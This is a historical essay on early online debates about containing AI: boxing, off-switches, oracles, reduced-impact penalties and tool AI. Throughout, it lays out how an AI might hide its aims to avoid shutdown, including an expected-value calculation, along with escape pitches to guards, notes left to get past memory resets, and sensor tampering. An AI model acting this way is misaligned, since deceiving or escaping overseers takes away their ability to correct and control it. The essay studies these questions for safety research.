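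Copies make the AI harder to stop but slightly less inclined to hide, because it loses less by being switched off. If there is an even chance that a copy survives a shutdown, being switched off is worth 50 to the AI instead of 0. Acting openly is then worth 80 and hiding is worth 50 + 45*s*, so hiding is the better choice only if *s* is above about 0.67. People who list deception and copying together as reasons why a switch would fail can overlook that being good at either one reduces the AI's need for the other.

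### From threads to entries

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute in 2011, answered the question about boxing that year in the institute's *Singularity FAQ*, later renamed the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. He gave three reasons to suspect that an AI that only answers questions, with no internet connection or motors, would not stay contained in the long run. The AI would do its job better with more resources, so its owners would be tempted to let it out. The AI-Box experiment did not inspire confidence in containment. Other groups would also soon build more superintelligences, and nobody could contain them all.

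The argument from temptation is the same as Feynman's, without the story. It is the best of the three because it doesn't require unusual powers of persuasion. The argument from numbers is weaker than it seems because it also counts against Friendly AI. A commenter on Overcoming Bias had pointed this out about a similar objection in 2008.

The Alignment Forum page on boxing, part of a wiki shared with LessWrong, begins with the proposal that a physically isolated AI will be harmless even if it is unfriendly. The editors reply in one sentence that containing such an AI "in the long term" is "not regarded as likely", without saying who holds this view. By writing "in the long term", they concede that containment might work for a while, but they don't say whether they mean weeks or decades.

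Most of the escape routes it lists are things an AI might say to its guard. The AI could offer enormous wealth, claim that only it can prevent a catastrophe, or predict a disaster and then point out that it could have prevented it. The editors classed two other routes as more speculative. One is exploiting unknown physics, which Yudkowsky had listed among his main reasons in 1998. The other is threatening to simulate millions of copies of the guard and torture them.

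The AI could also claim to need outside resources to cure all diseases. On the wiki, the AI makes the pitch itself, whereas in Feynman's version the visitors asked. A reader of the wiki could reasonably conclude that a guard who ignores pitches would be safe.

The entry also helps people who want to build a box. The usual reply in a thread didn't, and neither did the link to the AI-Box experiment that a newcomer might receive in 2010. The entry says boxing "may add some degree of safety" to the development of a Friendly AI, which is the use Jimmy Wales had in mind in 2001. It refers readers to technical papers and lists measures such as limiting what goes in and out, encrypting parts of the program, and running the AI in a virtual world where bad intentions would show first.

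The list does not include an off-switch, although periodically resetting the AI's memory comes close. Resets could make deception much harder to sustain, because the AI would have to work out its situation again each time, but it might get around them by leaving notes to itself in its output.

An entry can also change without readers noticing. On 16 April 2020 an editor called Ruby cut nearly 3,000 characters from the page, including the ways an AI might get out, the containment measures and both judgements about whether boxing would work. Ruby replaced them with two short questions about whether people can keep the AI from interacting with the world and from convincing them to let it out. In August another editor, Multicore, added a description of the AI-Box experiment that mentioned Yudkowsky's wins in his first two games but not his losses in two later ones, though the page still linked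 to his essay about the later games. The losses were missing for about a month, until Ruby restored the old text on 12 September.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered both proposals in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). His questioner asks whether people could turn off or reprogram a superintelligence whose only job is to calculate digits of pi, once they notice that it is trying to take over the world. Alexander says no. A machine that is off calculates no digits, so one whose goal is to calculate as many digits as possible will work hard to stay on. He cites Omohundro for the general point.

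This is clearer than anything in the old threads, but Alexander explains why the machine would not *want* people to turn it off, when the questioner wants to know whether they *can*. That would be like setting *s* close to 1 in the worked example without mentioning it. He can defend the step because he has defined the machine as a superintelligence from the start. A reader worried about an early, clumsy AI could still conclude that the same flat "no" applies to it.

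Alexander was more generous about boxes, allowing that one might possibly be safe if researchers kept the AI deep underground, with no internet connection and only trained experts to talk to. But he argued that the AI would then be useless. If the researchers ask it for a cancer cure and inject the result into millions of people, they have opened the box. If they don't, another team will eventually be less careful. These are Billy Brown's 1998 argument about traps and Muehlhauser's argument about numbers, without Brown's exception for an AI only somewhat smarter than its keepers.

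AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site started by the AI safety educator Rob Miles. An early version of its entry on turning off a misbehaving AI granted that people could shut down weaker systems and that doing so would be a useful guardrail. It gave the stock reply only for an advanced AI that would not accept correction. Of these answers, it comes closest to stating the reply's assumption about capability.

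Readers of the FAQs could find in a minute an argument that might have taken a day to dig out of the SL4 archive, and they could read it without risking karma. But the FAQs left out the people who had objected. None of the answers includes James Rogers's plan to ration an AI's resources or Wales's jail for an AI that was probably Friendly. Each question covers the simplest form of the proposal, so a reader with a better version has to guess whether the answer still applies.

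### The red STOP button

In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a member whom others addressed as Mark announced that he was giving up the site and the reading group he ran there. He complained that the community drew firm conclusions from thought experiments. He wanted experimental data on how boxing works, how it fails, and how much this depends on the AI's structure. In the comments, he gave the belief that all boxing is doomed as an example of something a clever thought experiment could talk people into.

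Readers received Mark's post much better than Cannell's in 2010. Mark said he had not expected such an "overwhelmingly positive response", and several people asked him to write more.

Someone in the discussion had claimed that an AI would outsmart people in every way once turned on. Mark asked by what mechanism. He argued that an AI not programmed for social awareness would have to learn about people by trial and error, and that its overseers would notice. "We could, I don't know, pull the plug," he wrote. They could then study the data for as long as they liked before turning it back on, if they ever did. He also asked why anyone would be stupid enough to give it the means to act in the real world.

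Another member answered, "BECAUSE IT IS PROFITABLE." The member said that people already let software trade on real markets and robot arms assemble cars, and that nobody builds an AI just to keep it in a box. The member added that Mark was assuming the caution MIRI was trying to promote, and so had already accepted MIRI's argument.

Companies have since connected their AI systems to the internet, so the prediction about profit was right. It shows that owners probably won't use a box or a switch properly unless something makes them, but it doesn't show that either would fail if they did. Anyone persuaded by it has a reason to campaign for containment, which is roughly what Bill Hibbard and Eugen Leitl had been doing when the regulars told them it was hopeless.

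The same member recommended *That Alien Message*. Mark replied that it was fiction and therefore not evidence, and that he could just as easily write a story in which an AI trips over mundane obstacles and gets caught by decoys and fail-safe devices.

Another commenter imagined the AI saying, "Please dont unplug me, I am about to find a cure for cancer." Mark wrote that he would rush to press "the big red STOP button", pull the electrical cut-off, break the glass on a case of firearms and explosives, and then sit down and eat his hat. He argued that an AI that designs tiny machines or makes financial forecasts doesn't need to understand persuasion or human values, and doesn't need a camera that would show it someone reaching for the plug. If such a machine begged for its life, he argued, something must have gone wrong.

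This is a good test for a machine whose work has nothing to do with medicine. But Mark's list of suitable tasks included analysing data for SENS, a charity that researches ways to reverse ageing and counts cancer among its targets. For a machine doing that work, reporting a coming cure would be routine.

The commenter also said that the plea about cancer stood for any offer that suited the AI's job, and that a superintelligence would think of better offers than people could. Billy Brown had made the same kind of argument in 1998. The argument is a fair warning against relying on a list of known tricks, but it gives an overseer nothing to test, because any trick she rules out can be dismissed as just an example.

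The other objection was that the person at the button might not press it. Mark knew that the AI in the scenario was lying, but the man in the story would not, and he would have to risk being "reviled as the man who prevented a cure for cancer". In the worked example, this risk lowers the chance of a shutdown even without any deception. A laboratory could partly address this by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a shutdown and ensuring that nobody lost their job over a false alarm.

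Mark also thought it would be almost impossible for an AI to deceive programmers who were examining its goals for signs of deception, because it would have to be "meta-deceptive" and hide even the fact that it was hiding something. The commenter answered that a superintelligence could manage this, and that even simple AIs can work in ways that baffle their programmers. This was a serious problem for Mark's plan, because nobody in 2015 could look inside a large neural network and reliably tell what it was trying to achieve.

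The commenter conceded, though, that an AI would need to know about human psychology to talk its way out, and that it couldn't work this out from first principles. A boxed AI would have trouble getting that knowledge without getting out first. MIRI's scenario avoids this difficulty because its AI is supposed to make the whole world happy, so its makers have to teach it about people. The commenter thought a specialised AI was safer and more likely, but that its makers might relax and give it internet access, where it could learn everything it needed.

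Mark's best safeguard is to use an AI that knows nothing about persuasion. That isn't possible with today's language models, because they learn from human writing, but it might still be possible with a program that only designs proteins or molecules.

Neither of them quite drew out the lesson of the commenter's other example, a vaccine that protects against cancer but secretly makes everyone sterile. Mark replied that this could happen by accident with any drug, and that he would gladly take such a vaccine himself if people could freeze their eggs first. But switching off the AI would not recall the vaccine, a weakness that none of the four parts of the stock reply covers. A switch protects people only from what the AI would have done next, so it has to be combined with tests on whatever the AI has already produced.

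As an alternative to MIRI's approach, Mark proposed that researchers keep developing AI inside a secure experimental setup. They would study programs with limited general intelligence there to learn what safeguards more capable ones would need. Another member objected that this helps only if the setup holds, which was the point in dispute. That is true for the most capable systems, but researchers could start with programs too weak to get out and stop when they were no longer sure the setup would contain them.

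He also weighed the plan against the harm of waiting. About 100,000 people die every day of causes that he thought advanced technology could prevent, so he asked which could be ready sooner, a provably safe AI or an unproven one with reliable fail-safes. A member who also supported SENS replied that a good reason for hurrying doesn't make the resulting mistakes any less harmful. Neither estimated how much longer the provably safe AI would take or how much safer it would be, and whether to wait for it depends on both.

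In the end, the commenter agreed with MIRI that its conclusions followed from its premises, but doubted the premises. To the commenter, the scenario seemed to need "a kind of perfect storm" of a fast takeoff, excessive ambition and poor oversight. A self-described contrarian took a similar position in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a LessWrong thread that collected the best arguments against worrying about AI. This member would once have said "just pull the plug out", but had come to see some merit in the replies and was now a little more convinced of the general danger. MIRI's version still seemed "highly conjunctive" to them, meaning that many claims would all have to be true.

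That criticism fits some parts of the off-switch reply better than others. To defeat the switch by deception, an AI must have an aim worth hiding, understand that the switch exists, be able to fool its overseers, and keep fooling them for long enough. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. But copies of the AI and public dependence on it are separate ways the switch could fail, and each raises the total chance of failure. Doubting that an AI could lie well enough addresses only the deception route.

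## Restriction proposals in technical form, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 and 2012 some people on LessWrong proposed restrictions in enough detail that linking to the AI-Box experiment was not an adequate answer. One proposal included an algorithm and another a formula. Two of the people involved, an Oxford researcher and an adviser to donors, were hard to treat as newcomers. The replies were longer too, though the first began in the usual way.

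### Karl's sequence predictor

In April 2011, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* (Karl, 2011) described an oracle that would only continue sequences. It would run in a reasonable time by approximating Solomonoff induction, the ideal method from *That Alien Message*. Karl, a forum member, suggested giving the oracle the Singularity Institute's past publications, having it predict the future ones, and reading the predicted article that explained Friendliness in full.

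Karl used the term "program predictor" for a machine that could quickly guess what programs will output. Such a machine could approximate Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data. Karl would start with a predictor that was only good enough to be worth improving, and ask it which short program would generate the most accurate program predictor within a set number of steps. He would run that program, check the new predictor's accuracy, and repeat until he was satisfied. In his account, nothing in this process has goals or acts on the world.

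One member quoted *Dreams of Friendliness* in reply and complained that Karl was not the first person since that essay to announce, "I know, let's create an Oracle AI!" The member didn't mind people discussing the subject but wanted them to start from the earlier discussions.

Another member read the algorithm and asked how Karl could check a program predictor's accuracy without already having a good one. Karl said that in principle he could run every short program for an enormous number of steps and compare the results. Because that would take too long, he would have the current predictor estimate how the comparison would come out. The member objected that nothing would then reward a new predictor for correcting the old one's faults. This is a serious flaw, because if the old predictor wrongly predicts that some kind of program always prints zero, it will give a perfect score to a successor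 that makes the same mistake. Karl answered that a predictor need not rate itself as perfect, but that helps only with mistakes it estimates it might make. A better suggestion was to test each predictor on how well it compressed the output of randomly configured simple machines, because those machines are quick to run.

A defender of oracles who knew Yudkowsky's essay well then took Karl's side and called the essay "just wrong". The defender argued that a box printing the correct Solomonoff probabilities would not hide patterns in them to manipulate its operator, and that a program that searches chess positions won't "smash you in the face with a rook" to win. The defender agreed that an AI trained by reward would manipulate people, but thought many other designs were possible.

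### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A member called roystgnr answered the defender with a problem that arises even if the predictor has no goal beyond accuracy. Suppose a machine predicts tomorrow's events from past data, and people read the prediction and act on it, so tomorrow's events depend partly on the prediction. Once the machine has enough data to detect this, the accurate forecasts are the ones that stay true after people have heard them. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point, which roystgnr translated as "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

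In an example with invented numbers, a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore any published figure below 20%, but a higher one makes them panic and raises the chance of failure to 99%. The machine's forecast would therefore be accurate whether it published 5% or 99%.

The machine's choice between the two forecasts depends on how it works. Suppose it picks the one with the smallest expected squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For an accurate forecast *p*, this error is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% one. The machine therefore predicts the collapse and brings it about, because that outcome is closer to certain. roystgnr made the same point about the world as a whole, whose future would be much less variable "if only there weren't all those random humans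 mucking it up".

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. If police guard a house whenever the published chance of a burglary is 50% or more, and burglars always come when it is unguarded and never when it is guarded, every forecast is wrong. The machine does best by announcing 50%, which scores no better than an uninformed guess.

The defender of oracles replied, "Ooh, this looks right," and edited the earlier comment to say that its implications were wrong. This person had rejected Yudkowsky's essay but was persuaded by an argument that the essay didn't contain.

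It also undermines Karl's own example. If the machine prints an article that convinces the institute, the institute will publish it and so make the prediction come true. Any article persuasive enough to be published would therefore count as an accurate forecast, even if its theory of Friendliness was wrong.

Another member objected that Solomonoff induction only computes probabilities by a formula that treats right and wrong predictions alike, so nothing in it favors self-fulfilling prophecies. That seems correct for a machine that only follows the formula. But its owners would presumably notice that its published forecasts kept failing and replace it with a more accurate machine, which would select for machines that take their own influence into account. Machine-learning researchers later studied this loop under the name "performative prediction". Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) showed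 that a model repeatedly retrained on the world it influences will settle at a self-consistent forecast if people react to it mildly enough.

In 2012 somebody posted a draft FAQ answer about oracles on LessWrong, based partly on an older draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey. It used roystgnr's argument to claim that very powerful predictors behave as if they had goals. In the comments, a member proposed a fix. The machine would use a random number generator to print, with some small probability, "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". All its forecasts would describe what happens on a day when it prints that message, so a forecast could not influence the event it describes. In the bank example, the machine would answer 5%, because the depositors on such a day never see a figure.

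The fix was simple, and roystgnr, who had described every danger by comparing a world with a predictor to a world without one, was embarrassed to have missed it. But roystgnr doubted that a single silent day would be enough for questions about the distant future, and thought the answers would get less useful as people came to rely on the machine. If governments and companies made every decision with its help, its answer to every question about the economy might be that the economy crashes without a predictor. Someone else pointed out that people might just wait out a silent day, so the machine would predict a lot of waiting. After a long enough silence they might build another AI, and the first machine would then be predicting the second one's output.

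Given these objections, the fix works well only for short-term questions that people can leave unanswered for a day, such as tomorrow's share prices. The owners can also test it by sealing the forecast on a silent day and later comparing it with what happened. The discussion of why restrictions fail later led Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, to propose a new restriction on the same principle, an oracle that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

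### Armstrong's case for the oracle

Late in 2011, Armstrong, who worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a short argument on LessWrong that a safe oracle would be easier to build than a safe general AI. He argued that Hitler and Gandhi would write very different goals for a general AI, but both could give an oracle the same instruction, "Stay inside the box and answer questions accurately." The oracle's builders therefore would not have to resolve the hardest moral disagreements.

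A commenter answered that both men could also have written "Obey my commands". The comparison shows that an instruction can leave out the disputed values, but not that anyone can program a machine to follow it. Armstrong replied that a machine obeying commands would be a genie. A safe genie would have to understand what its master intended, he said, and so would probably have to be Friendly. He thought a safe oracle would not have to be Friendly, though he called this a judgement call.

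Another commenter raised a stronger objection, which assumed that the oracle would obey. In the commenter's example, somebody asks it how to bring about the greatest reduction in future human deaths, and it replies with a gene to insert into one's DNA. The commenter asked whether Armstrong would insert it, and whether he trusted everyone else not to. Others soon worked out that such a gene might make everyone sterile. This would be an accurate answer, because everyone alive will die once whatever happens, so the way to reduce future deaths is to stop people from being born. The commenter added that people would build an oracle only to change the world, and that putting "a super-unintelligent component", meaning people, between its answers and the results was unlikely to make it safer.

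The best reply came in the comments on the 2012 draft. A member pointed out that new drugs, and to some extent other new technologies, must pass safety tests before sale. An AI with aims of its own might design something to get past the tests, but a machine that only answers questions has no reason to. The member thought such a machine was about as likely to produce a hidden disaster as a well-meaning but fallible human. A reader may object that the risk is higher, because a much stronger search will find more strange answers than any human would.

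 The tests would still catch many of those answers, provided that people used them and that the harm showed up in time.

Armstrong wanted an oracle mainly because he saw little chance of anyone solving Friendly AI before somebody built a dangerous AI. He thought it more plausible to build a safe oracle first and use it to help design a Friendly AI, partly because people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them.

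Readers downvoted the post, which surprised Armstrong because his metaphorical posts usually scored higher than his technical ones. One commenter, who liked his paper on oracles, suspected the downvotes came because he had repeated a point without answering the arguments people had already made against it. A critic had said much the same about Jacob Cannell in 2010, but Armstrong was a professional who had just finished a paper on the subject.

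*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found weaknesses in them. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The paper thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for his help. That year, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute cited it in an overview of the institute's position, for the statement that building an oracle "is not without its own dangers". That statement leaves out the other half of the paper's conclusion, that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI.

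The 2012 draft went further and claimed that an oracle with goals is as hard to make safe as a Friendly AI, because its designers would have to forbid it from coercing people, tricking them into asking easy questions, simplifying the world to make prediction easier, and so on almost without end. One reader gave a deliberately ridiculous counterexample, an AI that is friendly while it is in the box and goes wild if it gets out. That AI would be safe only as an oracle, so making a safe oracle and making a Friendly AI can't be identical problems. The example doesn't show how much easier the oracle is, but the draft had offered no proof that it isn't easier.

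### A penalty for changing the world

In early 2012, Armstrong asked LessWrong for help with a more general restriction, meant to let an AI do a small job without changing much else (Armstrong 2012, *The mathematics of reduced impact*). The newcomer in *Dreams of Friendliness* had proposed an infinite penalty for any side effect, which would have left the AI unable to rank its options. Armstrong proposed a finite penalty and tried to define it.

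In his set-up, a "master" AI's only action is to write the program for a second AI, the "disciple". The program travels down a wire, where a random event usually lets it through but occasionally erases it. The master predicts the future in both cases. If the two predictions are very similar, the disciple has a low impact.

Comparing possible futures exactly would fail, because each one either contains a working disciple or doesn't. Armstrong therefore grouped futures that look alike on a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP, the sewage flowing through each city, and the pesticide used on strawberries. The master estimates each group's probability with and without the disciple, and the penalty is the sum of the differences.

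He also capped the master's reward at a thousand paper clips, so its score for the job runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a modest disciple has a 99% chance of making all thousand, while a disciple that takes over the world to guard the factory is certain to make them. The takeover raises the master's expected score by at most 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 would be enough to rule it out.

Yudkowsky thought Armstrong was "on fundamentally the wrong track", though he said he didn't know how to build an oracle either. Because of the butterfly effect, anything the disciple does will change the weather everywhere. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a large penalty to reduce would use self-replicating machines on a massive scale to push the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. He called the penalty "an obvious recipe" for building something that exerts a lot of power.

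The argument works only if harmless actions carry a large penalty that the AI can reduce by seizing power. If making the clips and stopping carries a penalty of 0.5 because of the weather, an AI that could control the weather would have up to 0.5 to gain. If the penalty is close to zero, the AI would gain almost nothing by reducing it.

A commenter whom others called Paul shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but didn't think Yudkowsky's criticism held up. He was very probably Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for help. He pointed out that the AI can always do nothing and can't get a reward above 1, so it would never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. Armstrong would need a measure that reliably gives a takeover a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful action a smaller one.

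Christiano then answered the argument about weather by pointing out that the penalty compares what the AI believes in the two cases. The AI may be sure that running the disciple will change which storms form, but if it can't tell which ones, it will give Florida the same chance of a hurricane either way. The penalty for Florida is then close to zero. Armstrong had made this point in his post, where he warned against measuring the chance that the two worlds differ.

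Yudkowsky replied with a story in which an oracle answers a question with "YES". Seeing the word makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out, and destroys Florida in the way most like a hurricane.

Christiano answered by suggesting a model in which a hurricane happens if an odd number of small events occur. If there are a thousand such events and the AI is 99% sure how each will turn out, adding one more event of its own changes its estimate of the chance of a hurricane by 0.98^1000, or about two in a billion. The AI would have to know almost everything about almost all the events before its own contribution made a noticeable difference to that estimate, so no realistic oracle could trace a hurricane to a sneeze.

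wedrifid, who had mocked Cannell's reverence for the brain in 2010, found a better example. The researchers ask whether a certain program ever halts. The answer amounts to a proof of a theorem that, unknown to them, will lead to new physics and a new source of energy. The oracle can foresee this without predicting any weather, and refusing to answer might be worse, because it would reveal how important the answer was. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid, and said that one predictable effect was enough to make his point.

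Christiano's version avoided even this, but only by making the AI care about nothing except the hour after it started. After thirty minutes, its keepers would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer. They would read the answer only when the hour was over, so its effects on the world would fall outside the period the penalty covered. Yudkowsky asked whether this was anything more than an AI that cares only about the next hour, with a short output and a bomb. Christiano described it as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box, and said he had argued for so long only to show that butterfly effects were not the problem. He agreed that the AI might still choose its answer maliciously, and he doubted that anyone could define "low impact" in a way that allowed useful work.

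Christiano was right about chaotic effects, and Yudkowsky and wedrifid were right about foreseeable ones. People want a useful answer for its foreseeable effects, so a measure has to separate the effects they want from the ones they don't. That problem had little to do with Yudkowsky's original objection, and it became clear only because Christiano rejected a bad argument even though he agreed with its conclusion.

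As another defence, Armstrong proposed counting the largest deviation on any measurement at any moment, so that the AI couldn't take over the world first and tidy up afterwards. One commenter wrote, "I call bullshit," and dismissed this as "buzzwords". After Armstrong explained his reasoning, the commenter withdrew the word but still thought the idea was magical thinking. Others objected that the AI could tamper with the sensors, and that a design too complicated to have obvious flaws is not safe. Armstrong suggested testing the design on toy problems to see whether an AI could find a way around it.

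Armstrong kept working on the idea. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), he built an example around the approach he thought most promising and asked readers to look for reasons it wouldn't work at all before worrying about whether it was practical. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) presented low impact as an alternative to giving an AI safe goals. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, linked to the 2012 post in its November 2014 research guide, although Yudkowsky had told Armstrong he was on the wrong track.

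Researchers have not found a measure that does everything Armstrong wanted. Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that it was probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that did not depend on what people value. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, in which nobody can say how much a change to the bucket matters without knowing something about what people want. Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that no natural line separates important effects from trivial ones has held up better than his claim about nanotechnology. But an impact measure may still need much less information about human values than a Friendly AI would.

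### Karnofsky's tool AI

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had received repeated requests to assess the Singularity Institute. In 2011, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, discussed the institute's arguments with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the published exchange (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if its behaviour departs from what its makers expect. Karnofsky questioned the value of doing this research so far in advance.

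A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted it on 11 May 2012, and only on LessWrong, because he thought everyone interested would see it there.

Karnofsky began with the institute's own plan. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute switched on an AI that it believed to be Friendly and let it reshape the world, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them as they proceed. Jeff Bone had asked in 2001 how anyone could know that a mind would stay Friendly, and Karnofsky raised the same question on behalf of potential donors.

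Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating from existing data which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the next-best options. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act.

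He distinguished this from the oracles the institute had discussed, which he took to be either hostile agents locked in a box or agents that want to answer questions. His tool would want nothing, so it would have no reason to trick anyone. It could also help researchers test a set of goals before putting them in an agent.

Karnofsky anticipated three replies. The first was that an AI would have to rewrite itself and so become an agent. He answered that a tool could stop after a fixed number of rounds of improvement. The second was that a tool would seek more data. He answered that it would treat its data as fixed and could recommend collecting more. The third, which others had already put to him, was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, and that the remedy was security to stop people from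 launching unsafe agents. Bill Hibbard and Eugen Leitl had wanted similar measures.

A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asked how a tool ordered to optimise something differs, at the level of the machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. Under Karnofsky's definition, the difference in a simple program is whether a line of code prints the result or carries it out. The difference is less clear if the program may also fetch data from other computers, which he was willing to allow.

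The definition also avoids roystgnr's problem, provided the tool scores each action by what would happen if someone took it and ignores how people will react to the display. But it relies heavily on the display. A driver can see everything that matters about a route on one screen, whereas a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and millions of consequences, of which the tool could show only a few. The highest-scoring plan could include a terrible consequence that nobody had programmed the tool to show. Removing the motive to deceive therefore addresses the danger of an AI that wants to escape, but only partly addresses Billy Brown's 1998 worry about what people would do with a superintelligence's designs.

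Another commenter argued that a tool advising human traders would lose to programs that trade within milliseconds, so its owners would be under pressure to remove the human. Developers have since turned text predictors into agents for similar commercial reasons. Karnofsky could fairly call this a failure of security rather than of the tool.

### The institute's answers

Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and allowed Karnofsky to quote his response. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put tool AI in the second group, maintaining that the institute had an answer but admitting that it had failed to explain it. He repeated this in a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and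 said that the institute was working hard to fix both kinds of problem.

Karnofsky wrote that the closest thing to an answer he had found in public was *Dreams of Friendliness*, which he considered vague on this point. He also wrote that the institute's papers assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. He noticed that Shane Legg seemed to have something like a tool in mind in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, and that the discussion had ended without a resolution.

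Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each wrote a full reply that summer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, said he valued Karnofsky's work and thought him "capable of changing his mind about Big Things". Yudkowsky's reply covered only tool AI, and noted that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not found the idea obvious either. That is a fair answer to Karnofsky's suggestion that tool AI should be everyone's default picture, but a weaker excuse for the institute, since Legg had described his probability table to Yudkowsky four years earlier. Karnofsky responded to both in the comments on their posts.

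Other members' responses varied more. One called the critique "amateurish rambling". Another answered that Karnofsky might be an amateur but had worked hard to understand the institute's position, and that the institute was right to admit its writings contained no answer for a non-specialist. A third called the critique excellent and proposed a separate thread for each objection "so that each receives the attention it deserves". The critique was among the site's highest-scoring posts for years.

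zero call's suggestion of physical restraints in 2010 had got a score of minus two and a link. Some of the difference is easy to justify, because zero call made a brief suggestion and Karnofsky wrote thousands of words after reading most of what the institute had published. But Cannell had also written at length and read the earlier posts on boxing, and he lost all his karma. Karnofsky had influence over donations and had discussed his objections with the institute's supporters for a year, so its leaders had reasons to answer him that didn't apply to Cannell.

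Standing in the community didn't guarantee a good reception either, as Armstrong's downvoted post shows. Yudkowsky replied several times to Armstrong's technical post, sometimes scornfully, but Armstrong and Christiano could see which step he disputed and answer it. Legg had a similar exchange with Yudkowsky in 2008, which stayed in the comments under an essay that regulars kept linking to. The institute's leaders wrote their full replies about tools only after Karnofsky had advised donors not to give.

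## Later evidence on the effect of the stock replies

Karnofsky complained in 2012 that he could find no clear written answer from the Singularity Institute. People who knew the institute well had been making the same complaint since 2010. Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but had not seen "a clear logical argument" for the institute's main claim. Goertzel had once held the title of director of research at the institute and still advised it. The institute had also helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI.

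### "Have you done the reading?"

The claim was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel couldn't find the argument for this, so he assembled it himself from four premises. A mind picked at random would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them. An AI past a certain level would be fairly likely to improve itself faster than anyone could stop it. Such rapid self-improvement would probably end badly unless the AI's makers had designed it to be provably Friendly. He found the first premise plausible and had seen no careful argument for the other three.

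He preferred to build weak systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved before anyone decided whether to go further. This approach, like James Rogers's plan in 2000 to ration an AI's resources, is safe only while the systems stay weak.

Goertzel also objected to how people argued with him. After he blogged about OpenCog, people influenced by the institute "swamped" the comments, and one told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". These critics were themselves calling for a restriction, since they wanted a researcher to stop work. In 2002, Eugen Leitl had wanted regulators to make people stop, but the critics could only apply moral pressure. Yudkowsky had told Leitl that a slowdown would hold back the more careful groups first, and the same objection applies to a slowdown enforced through blog comments.

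In a comment, Goertzel summed up his usual conversation with the institute's supporters. He asks why OpenCog would kill everyone. They say the argument is complex, but he would understand it if he read LessWrong. He says he has read it and asks for a systematic version. They say nobody has had time to write one.

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and donated to the institute, asked the site's readers in 2010 whether he should believe the institute's claims. He wanted to see the data behind the probabilities and some review by outsiders, and without them he thought the claims seemed to lack a foundation. The thread grew to more than 600 comments. Yudkowsky answered several points but was busy preparing for a conference, so he told people who wanted links to the supporting posts to find them themselves, and some members did. In another comment, the writer, very probably also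 Yudkowsky, first asked whether Kruel had done the reading.

In a later exchange, Kruel said he had read about thirty posts and would need half a year to read the rest. He asked whether people without that much time were excluded from the discussion. His opponent was almost certainly Scott Alexander, who later wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*. He replied that it would be rude to exclude Kruel, but that someone who hasn't read the best arguments is less likely to be right. He wrote that it is unfair for a theist to refuse to listen to an atheist until she has read every theologian, but sensible for a neurosurgeon to ignore advice from someone who has never studied medicine. He wasn't sure which of these Kruel's case was closer to.

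A newcomer had better grounds for doubting the reading on boxing than a layman has for doubting a surgeon, because surgeons can point to their patients' results, while the reading consisted mostly of arguments, a short story and a few games with secret transcripts.

Kruel had some data from a survey of the site's members. In it, 38.5% said they had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's main series of essays, but only 16.5% named unfriendly AI as the existential risk they feared most. So at least 57% of those who had read that much named something else. One member who had named another risk pointed out that doing so didn't mean agreeing with Kruel. The figures don't cover boxing an AI, but they make it hard to believe that readers simply absorbed whatever the site taught.

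By his own count, Kruel also wrote to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists. He said many told him that his fears came from ignorance and that he should come back when he knew enough to ask intelligent questions. LessWrong dismissed people who doubted that AI was a danger in much the same way.

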